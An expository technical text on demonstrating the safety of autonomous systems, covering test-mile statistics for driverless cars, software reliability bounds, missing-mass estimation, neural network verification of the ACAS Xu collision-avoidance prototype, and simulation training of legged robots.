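The US death rate has risen slightly since then. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives the 2024 rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the target to about 250 million miles. Waymo's cars have now covered a similar distance without a driver. But a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, points out that judging vehicles already in wide use is different from deciding whether to allow them. Kalra and Paddock were asking about the decision to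 allow them, which is made when a company has only its test fleet.

### Starting again after an update

The 3/n bound applies only to the software version that drove the miles, so the strict approach is to restart the count at zero after each update. A fleet that drives 5 million miles between updates could then never establish a bound below 3 ÷ 5 million, or 60 deaths per 100 million miles. That is 55 times the human rate Kalra and Paddock used.

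Discarding all the earlier miles is usually too strict, because most of the software stays the same and a change such as a new passenger display has little to do with braking. But someone has to argue that the old miles still count, and that argument can be wrong, as Waymo's school-bus violations after its August 2025 release show.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) lists software updates as his first objection to relying on accumulated miles. His second is that the surroundings also change, so old miles can become less relevant even if the software stays the same.

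### Earlier work on aircraft software

Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic had precedents in aerospace more than 20 years earlier. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, noted with disappointment that their journal paper mentions neither of the main ones.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

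Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

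Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In tests of one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

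A bad repair can make software worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure that the repair caused.

They derive a simple rule for software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours is:

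t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the chance of a thousand more is therefore 50 percent, but the chance of a million more is only about 0.1 percent.

An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by using other evidence, such as the track record of the team's development method, but that evidence is usually thin. Under similar assumptions, a method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding in the next one. Ten successes in ten projects give 92 percent, which is far too low to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

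Cars have an easier target than aircraft. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the death rate for human driving at 25 mph is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the common aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the particular system, the evidence available and how much testing people can afford. They reject the idea that their earlier work set a fixed limit.

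### A few common hazards or many rare ones

The 3/n rule treats test driving only as a way to measure safety, but developers also use test drives to find and correct hazards. How much this helps depends on how the total risk is divided among the hazards.

Two hypothetical fleets each average one serious failure per million miles. One fleet has ten hazards, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million miles on average. The other has 100,000 hazards, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion miles on average. After each fleet drives 30 million miles, its engineers perfectly correct every hazard that has caused a failure. The probability that a hazard with rate r per mile has appeared at least once in n miles is 1 − e^(−rn).

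| | Fleet with 10 hazards | Fleet with 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each hazard per mile | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Total risk per mile | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Failures expected in 30 million miles | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that a given hazard has appeared | 95% | 0.03% |
| Share of the risk left after corrections | 5% | 99.97% |

Both teams see about 30 failures and do their work equally well. The team with ten hazards has almost solved its problem, while the team with 100,000 has corrected about 30 of them and can expect another 30 failures in the next 30 million miles. To remove 95 percent of its risk, the second team would need to drive 300 billion miles, about the total driven in the United States in five weeks.

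In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe if there is a "heavy tail", meaning that rare events are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk. In that case, he argues, the car also needs some way to notice that it has encountered something unexpected.

The calculation assumes that each correction removes just one hazard, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 100 families of 1,000, and correcting one member corrects the whole family. Each family then causes a failure once in 100 million miles, and correcting the failures found in 30 million miles would remove about 26 percent of the risk instead of 0.03 percent. Waymo's rule of slowing down inside a suspected construction zone is a correction that applies to many hazards at once.

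Retraining a learned controller might also fix whole families of cases at once, or it might not fix even the case that prompted it. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that bad habits are harder to remove from end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving commands, though he calls this speculation.

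### What roads seem to be like

Real roads probably have both common and rare hazards. Waymo reported 24 closed-lane incidents in its June and November 2026 recalls, so that hazard is common enough for cars to encounter it repeatedly in ordinary driving. The towed pickup in Phoenix was much rarer, and there may be thousands of other oddities like it.

Koopman expects rare road situations to matter most. He notes that after spending tens of billions of dollars, companies still rely on remote staff to help cars through unusual situations. That reliance could reflect a heavy tail of rare situations, but it could also reflect a short list of hazards that engineers have trouble correcting. The closed-lane incidents look more like the second explanation.

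Some evidence suggests that driving behaviour itself has heavy tails. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a shifted power law to data on human drivers and automated cars from several continents, and reports a good fit for rare, dangerous events as well as common ones. Under a power law, extreme behaviour becomes rarer only slowly. If the chance of exceeding a deviation falls with the cube of its size, doubling the deviation makes exceeding it eight times less likely, whereas on a bell curve, going from four standard deviations to eight makes it about 50 billion times less likely.

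This supports taking extreme behaviour seriously. It is weaker evidence about how many different hazards exist, because a single hazard, such as the car ahead braking hard, can account for much of a heavy tail.

### Estimating what is still missing

A developer can get a more direct answer from its own records. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), another piece by Koopman, recommends tracking how often surprises occur. He counts only gaps in what the designers knew or asked for, not ordinary programming mistakes. If surprises happen every hour in testing, they will probably continue at about that rate after release. The 3/n rule works here too, so 300,000 hours without a surprise would support a bound of one per 100,000 hours.

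The arrival rate alone cannot tell our two imaginary fleets apart, because both have 30 failures. What differs is how often the same hazard comes up again. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, makes use of this:

chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

The method works because an observation would have been new to someone who had seen all the others if, and only if, its kind appears once in the full record. The share of observations whose kind appears only once therefore estimates how often the next observation will be of a new kind.

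For the fleet with 100,000 hazards, all 30 failures will almost certainly come from different hazards, so the estimate is 30/30, or 100 percent. For the fleet with ten hazards, we expect only about 1.5 hazards to appear exactly once, so the estimate is 1.5/30, or 5 percent. These estimates match the shares of remaining risk in the table.

A more realistic log might contain 200 surprises, with 50 kinds seen once, 20 kinds seen twice and the rest more often. The chance that the next surprise is a new kind is then about 50/200, or 25 percent. If surprises arrive every 10,000 miles, the fleet should meet a new kind about every 40,000 miles.

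One example may not be enough to train on. Good-Turing reasoning also gives the chance that the next surprise will be of a kind seen exactly once. This is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the total, or 40/200 = 20 percent. Adding the 25 percent chance of a kind never seen before gives a 45 percent chance that the next surprise will be of a kind the team has met at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine-learning systems, with a threshold for how many examples of a situation a system needs before anyone should rely on it there.

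*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n observations. The typical error is therefore at most about 6 percentage points with 200 surprises and 14 with 30.

That guarantee assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change, and driving can violate both conditions. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day in May 2026, and counting them as separate observations would make that hazard look more familiar than it was. Moving to a snowier city changes the distribution, and so does a software update if the log records failures. Once a hazard has been successfully corrected, it doesn't cause a second failure, so it stays in the "seen once" column and the estimate comes out too high. It is better to log every encounter with an unusual situation, including those the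 car handled well.

People also have to decide which situations count as the same kind. The share that counts as new can range from nearly everything, if each flooded street is its own kind, to almost nothing, if "water on the road" is a single kind. A sensible test is whether one correction would deal with both of the situations being compared. Even then, the estimate measures how often new kinds appear, not how much harm they do. A fleet could have only a 1 percent chance that its next surprise is of a new kind and still face most of its danger from new kinds.

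### Making rare events happen more often

Simulation lets engineers spend less time on uneventful driving. In importance sampling, they build a model P of normal traffic, which gives the probability of each situation and of other road users' behavior. They then simulate from a different distribution, Q, in which dangerous situations are far more common. To correct for this, they weight each observed failure by P/Q, the ratio of its probability in normal traffic to its probability in the simulation.

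Suppose a type of crash has a one-in-a-million chance per simulated trip under P. The engineers choose Q so that it happens in one trip out of ten, so the ratio P/Q is 0.00001. In 1,000 trips they see about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce as many crashes.

Actual gains are harder to measure. Dietterich reports a test of a runway-detection system in which a search method placed 57.2 percent of its samples in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6 percent for ordinary random sampling. The search therefore produced about 95 times as many failures per sample. That is a large gain, but the estimated chance of failure was 0.58 percent, or about one in 170, which is very high by road-safety standards. Finding 95 times as many failures also does not necessarily make the final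 estimate 95 times as efficient.

*A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) cites several methods of this type for road traffic, including one for cars following each other and another that uses reinforcement learning. Such methods could make Kalra and Paddock's distances much more manageable if engineers can trust the traffic model.

The result can be no more accurate than P. If drivers cut in and brake hard ten times as often as they do in the model, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low, and more simulation will reduce the random error but not this bias. Engineers can check P against known crash rates. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law* does this with its own model and reports simulated crash rates consistent with real ones. A match in the total is encouraging, but errors in the rates of different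 types of crash could cancel out.

Importance sampling also cannot find anything that P gives zero probability. If the traffic model contains no vehicles towed backwards, no choice of Q will produce one that the engineers can count. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point in 2011, when faster computers had already made very long simulated tests practical. They wrote that as the number of tests stops being the main limit, doubts about the test set-up matter more, including whether it can correctly recognise a failure.

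## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

Road tests and simulations cover only the situations that come up in them, whereas verification covers every input in a stated set. One of the most popular test cases for verification is a group of 45 small neural networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers built them as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, part of a new family of collision avoidance systems. (Airliners now carry an older system, TCAS II.)

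### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, computed the best advice for each situation, and stored the results in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

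Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put the total size of these networks at under 3 megabytes. The system has seven inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder") | 0 to 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | Full circle |
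| Intruder's heading, measured from the aircraft's own heading | Full circle |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | Five possibilities |

The last two inputs select one of the 45 networks. That network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units each, and outputs a score for each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

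Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but the networks also produce advice for every point between the entries. An earlier team had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because simulations cannot prove that the network has no faults on inputs nobody simulated.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum z of the values from the previous layer and outputs:

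v = max(0, z)

When z is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. When z is positive, the unit is on and passes z along unchanged. Linear rules describe both cases:

on: z ≥ 0 and v = z

off: z ≤ 0 and v = 0

Fixing every unit as on or off turns the network into a list of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such lists, can then determine whether any input satisfies them all. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, too many for any computer to try.

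To prove a property, a verification program searches for an input that violates it. The program combines the network's constraints with the allowed range of inputs and the opposite of the desired output. If no input satisfies all of these constraints, the property holds for every input in the range. If one does, it is a counterexample that engineers can run on the network.

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of the combinations by letting a unit break its rule temporarily and repairing it later. A network with one input, x, and two units is enough to show how this works:

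a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the question is whether y can reach 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. It raises y to 0.5, which breaks y = a + b, so it raises a to 0.5 as well. Now a no longer equals max(0, x), so it raises x to 0.5. The rule for b still holds, because max(0, −0.5) is zero. Every constraint is now satisfied, so y can reach 0.5, and Reluplex showed this without trying the units as on and off separately.

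We can also prove that y never exceeds 1. Since x is never negative, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so y = x, and x is at most 1.

The ACAS Xu networks are harder to verify because some units can be either on or off within the range of inputs. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with it off. Each split narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units often determined whether the rest were on or off.

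### Ten properties of single decisions

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the prototype. Six of them show the range of results:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Similar to property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
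| 3. Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching | Some turn | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | False for the 1 network tested |

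The proofs took a long time. For property 1, the 41 successful ones needed about 110 hours in total.

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that engineers had already noticed in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. The failures of property 2 were less serious. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The property was too strict, which is a common risk when engineers translate "safe" into inequalities.

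Reluplex's results were also not fully rigorous proofs, because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the rounding errors small.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a network property has a counterexample is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed input by running the network once and seeing whether the output violates the property.

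An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Katz and colleagues proved that checking networks of on-off units is NP-complete by showing that such networks can represent a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause on a list is true. Each clause joins three terms with "or", as in "p or q or not r".

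With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single on-off unit is enough to evaluate "p or q or r":

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

The result is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. For "not r", the network uses 1 − r. It then adds the results for all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause is satisfied.

The inputs also have to be exactly 0 or 1, although a network accepts anything in between. One way to enforce this is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equal zero for each input x. Between 0 and 1, this is true only at the two ends. The network can then output n exactly when the answer to the logic problem is yes.

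Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time program can decide, for every network and property, whether the network has the property. This limit applies to the worst case. The most naive method would have to try all 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but networks trained for a practical task are often much easier to verify than that.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The leading programs use graphics processors to calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's values, and split the problem into smaller pieces where those bounds are too loose to give an answer.

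One of the three programs, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The competition also showed that verification programs have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and 58 from nnenum as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, but none from Vibecheck. Eventually they want to require each program to output a proof that separate software can check, so that engineers don't have to trust the program.

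### Why correct advice does not keep aircraft apart

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at about 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. The networks advise a turn, but at 3 degrees per second no turn can move the aircraft far enough in that time. The property therefore doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision, which would require good advice much earlier.

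The property also doesn't specify which way to turn, so a network could advise left one second and right the next and satisfy it both times, while the aircraft flew more or less straight.

Properties like this are open-loop because they concern a single use of the network. Keeping aircraft apart is a closed-loop property, so to prove it, researchers have to combine the networks with equations for how the aircraft move and follow the combined system through every second of an encounter.

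### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety for the full range of speeds and directions. They made several assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft's own speed is also constant.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

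A real system would have to work without these assumptions, but it should at least be safe with them.

Any approach within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, counted as a collision. Encounters had to begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

The method rounds the state of the encounter to a grid before passing it to the networks. The initial grid spacing was 500 feet for position, 100 ft/s for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Every state within a cell of the grid gets the same advice, so running the network once is enough to check the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or design because it doesn't require analysing the units inside the network.

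Next they divided all possible collisions into groups:

| Quantity | Number of divisions |
|---|---|
| Position of the aircraft relative to the intruder | 4 |
| Own speed | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Own heading | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Vertical motion (same altitude throughout, or closing vertically) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 starting partitions. For each one, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. For example, an intruder flying east at 1,100 ft/s was 1,100 feet further west. If the other aircraft was making a weak right turn, its heading was 1.5 degrees further left.

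The program then checks whether the system would have advised a weak right turn from that earlier state. The advice depends on the previous advisory, so the program tries all five possibilities. It discards every cell where the network gives different advice, because an encounter could not have passed through that cell on its way to this collision. It repeats the process for the remaining cells, going back another second each time.

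If the search runs out of cells, no starting point outside the system's range can lead to that group of collisions. If it gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a permitted starting point to a collision. Working out which states a system can reach is called reachability analysis. Doing it backwards saves a lot of work here because most starting positions never lead anywhere near a collision.

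A path found this way might result only from the rounding, so in their third step Bak and Tran replayed it. They took a starting point from the middle of the suspect region and simulated the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft collided again, the failure was real; otherwise, the program made the grid finer and searched again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a real failure in the original one.

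### Failures within a minute

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the first ones also led to collisions in the original networks. Bak and Tran published four examples in detail:

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happened | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear | 309 feet |
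| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path | 254 feet |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system kept advising a right turn until the end | 499 feet |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advice changed from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | Under 500 feet |

In the first case, the network gave sensible advice too late. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining the networks on more distant encounters.

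The second case is more worrying, because the system caused the collision. The intruder was coming from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its way. If both had flown straight, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away, by a rough calculation from the published starting positions. Developers often judge such systems by how much they reduce the total number of near-collisions across many simulations, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

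The fourth failure probably comes from how the system measures direction. It records angles from −180 to +180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind the aircraft is at both ends of the scale. As the intruder crossed behind the aircraft, the input jumped from one end to the other although the intruder had hardly moved, and the advice reversed. An engineer could remove this jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead, which change smoothly all the way round.

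The speeds in the first two cases are unusual. An intruder at 1,100 ft/s is flying at close to the speed of sound at sea level, while the other aircraft is flying about as fast as a small propeller plane. Such encounters are presumably rare, so these failures are weak evidence about the system's average safety, but they show that it is not safe throughout its intended operating range.

The networks were also early prototypes, as the paper's title makes clear. The failures don't show that the finished ACAS Xu system is unsafe.

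### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and used a finer grid, with steps of 250 feet and 50 ft/s. The program ruled out every collision in that range after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a large server.

The proof covers the version with rounded inputs. The original networks can give different advice at two points in the same cell, and the program checked only one of those points. A manufacturer could close this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft, so that it flies with the system the program verified. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, although rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse.

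Another gap is that the program checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,200 ft/s can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The program examined many almost identical encounters with slightly different timing, which makes a missed collision less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

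The speed range is a more practical limitation. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than most airliners cruise and far beyond what most drones can reach. When Bak and Tran tried 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and refining the grid revealed the real collision at 964 ft/s in the table above. The proof would no longer apply to an aircraft that slowed down to land.

### What random simulation missed

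Bak and Tran also ran ordinary simulations under the same ideal assumptions, with starting positions and speeds chosen evenly at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained an average of 17.07 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07.

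With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters, a team running a single batch would see no collisions about 93 percent of the time. The same problem limits road testing, even though simulated encounters are far cheaper than road miles.

The random runs also gave a misleading picture of when the system fails. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the aircraft's own speed averaged 133 ft/s in the failures, and the intruder's averaged 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two.) None of the failures in these 150 million runs had an own speed above 452 ft/s or an intruder slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found a collision at the same altitude with an own speed of 882 ft/s, and another with an intruder at 390 ft/s. Engineers who saw only the random runs might reasonably have concluded that aircraft flying at 500 ft/s were safe.

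| | Highest own speed in a collision | |
|---|---|---|
| | **Random simulation** | **Backward search** |
| Same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Closing vertically | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation can still estimate how often collisions would happen in practice. The earlier team that simulated 1.5 million encounters could do this because it included sensor errors and drew the manoeuvres from a statistical model of real flights. Bak and Tran's search cannot provide such an estimate because it does not account for how likely each encounter is.

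### When the intruder turns

A proof holds only for encounters that meet its assumptions. If an intruder flying at 1,000 ft/s begins a turn of 3 degrees per second, ten seconds later it is about 2,600 feet to the side of its original straight path, more than five times the collision distance. The backward search covered only straight paths, so its result doesn't apply to this encounter, even if every other assumption holds. The networks may still avoid the intruder, but nobody has proved that they will.

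Researchers could include turns in the analysis, but the number of possible sequences of turns would multiply with every step, as it does with an insulin user's meals and exercise. Even if a program grouped many of these sequences together, the sets of possible positions would still grow much faster than with a single straight path.

No advice can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder whose pilot is trying to hit it, so even with more computing power, no proof of safety can cover every possible manoeuvre. Engineers have to decide which ones to include. They might include turns of up to 3 degrees per second, for instance, and leave out anything sharper. The unanticipated input is then a manoeuvre outside these limits. This is still better than listing situations one by one, because a limit on the turn rate covers countless paths that nobody has thought of individually.

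If a sensor's position measurement can be wrong by 300 feet, the encounter may fall into a neighbouring cell of the grid, where the network could give different advice. A proof would also have to check every cell that the measurement might indicate. An earlier analysis of a simpler collision avoidance system could allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, but it considered only one fixed speed for each aircraft and took 227 hours of processor time. With the same two speeds but none of those uncertainties, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of their larger networks safe in about a minute.

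### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification researchers run a separate annual competition for closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which four programs attempted the same 12 problems as the year before. Five programs took part in 2025.

The problems are small. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed behind another car that suddenly slows down. The programs have to show that the gap stays safe for five seconds, given a range of starting speeds for the following car that varies by less than 1 percent. Another problem uses a system related to ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with three inputs and five layers of 20 units, and it allows for some variation in how the pilot responds. Sasaki and colleagues still call reasoning about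 networks inside physical systems a key challenge.

The open-loop competition has started to include closed-loop questions. One set of 12 builds the equations of motion into the network, so an ordinary verification program can check the whole loop. Three programs answered all 12, proving the property in six and refuting it in the other six. The systems in this set have two to six state variables.

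The number of variables matters because of how grids grow. With 100 steps for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, while one with six has a trillion. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe an alternative that needs no grid, called a barrier certificate. It is a function B that gives each state x a number and meets three conditions:

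- B(x) is at or below some level η for every permitted starting state.
- B(x) is above η for every unsafe state.
- B(x) never increases as the system moves.

A system that starts at or below η can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs. For two aircraft, a suitable function would have to combine their distance, speeds and headings into a single measure of danger that the controller never allows to rise. Such a function is often hard to find, and failing to find one doesn't prove the system is unsafe.

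All of these methods normally require equations for the physical system, but Samari and colleagues point out that accurate equations are often unavailable or too complicated to use. They review several hundred papers on replacing the equations with measurements. Measurements don't show how the system behaves between and beyond the measured points, so some methods assume a limit on how quickly the behaviour can change from one point to the next. Engineers need a good reason to believe this assumption, as they do for the limit on an intruder's turn rate.

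A weaker guarantee is easier to obtain for large systems. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a controller in simulation, searches for scenarios in which it fails, and uses those failures to improve it. When the search finds no more, the chance of a failure is below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence. For 95 percent confidence and a limit of one in a thousand, this takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for test miles. The method worked on a simulated humanoid robot, which is far too complicated for a grid. But the guarantee applies to scenarios drawn at random from the simulator, so it allows for some failures and doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out.

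### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation software standards rely on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. This is hard with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, report that existing processes have accommodated machine learning in a few applications, such as recognising runway signs, up to the middle of the five criticality levels. The more critical levels need new methods.

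The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations for learned components in a concept paper, which Christensen and colleagues summarise. Developers must define the operational design domain and show that their data represent it. They must quantify how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its training data, and check the model against a formal specification. They also need evidence that the model behaves stably throughout the operational design domain, including at its edges and in unusual combinations of conditions. EASA does not consider statistical testing sufficient on its own.

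The US Federal Aviation Administration has also issued initial guidance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known in drafts as ARP6983 and ED-324. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, described it as forthcoming in August 2026.

One proposal for meeting EASA's requirements is a "Safety Net", which combines a neural network with a small table of its mistakes. Engineers run the network on every entry of the original table and record each entry where its advice is wrong. In flight, the system looks in the table of mistakes first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97 percent of entries. For a simplified horizontal system, the combination took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

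This guarantees that the system gives the same advice as the original table at every grid point. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs between grid points unless the system rounds them first, as Bak and Tran's does. An earlier Safety Net compared the network with the table over whole regions, including inputs between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and no vertical separation between the aircraft.

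The Safety Net also depends on the original table being right. If the table's advice leads to a collision, a system that reproduces it perfectly will collide too. Bak and Tran's backward search could check the table for such advice, since it works with any controller that uses a grid.

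## Training four-legged robots to withstand disturbances

Bak and Tran could prove their result for fast aircraft because two aircraft flying at constant speed follow simple equations. A four-legged robot crossing rubble is much harder to describe because its feet slip and catch, and its load and the ground keep changing. Engineers usually rely on robustness training in simulation rather than proof.

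### Learning to walk in simulation

The policy that controls the robot is a neural network that typically runs about 50 times a second. Each time, it receives the speed the user has requested and measurements such as the joint angles and the direction of gravity, and outputs a target angle for each joint. A simpler motor controller turns these targets into torques.

Nobody shows the policy the correct leg movements. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high rewards more likely. The objective is:

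maximise over θ: E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here θ is the network's weights, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many simulated walks. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The reward usually gives points for matching the requested speed and deducts points for tilting, jerky movements and wasted energy. A fall ends the walk, so the policy also misses the points it could have gained afterwards.

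Learning this way takes far more practice than a real robot could withstand. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, describe training at ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes the ANYmal robot. They ran 8,192 simulated robots at once, for about 590 million steps in total per policy. At 50 steps a second, that is 137 days of continuous walking.

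### Randomising the physics

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, and a policy can learn to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without random variation that survived about as well in simulation as the policies trained with it. But policies trained without variation fell immediately on the real machine, which vibrated strongly.

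Domain randomization gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. *KiRAS* (2026) lists the ranges its researchers used for a small four-legged robot:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Change in body mass | −0.5 to +0.25 kg |
| Shift in the centre of mass, along each axis | −2 to +5 cm |
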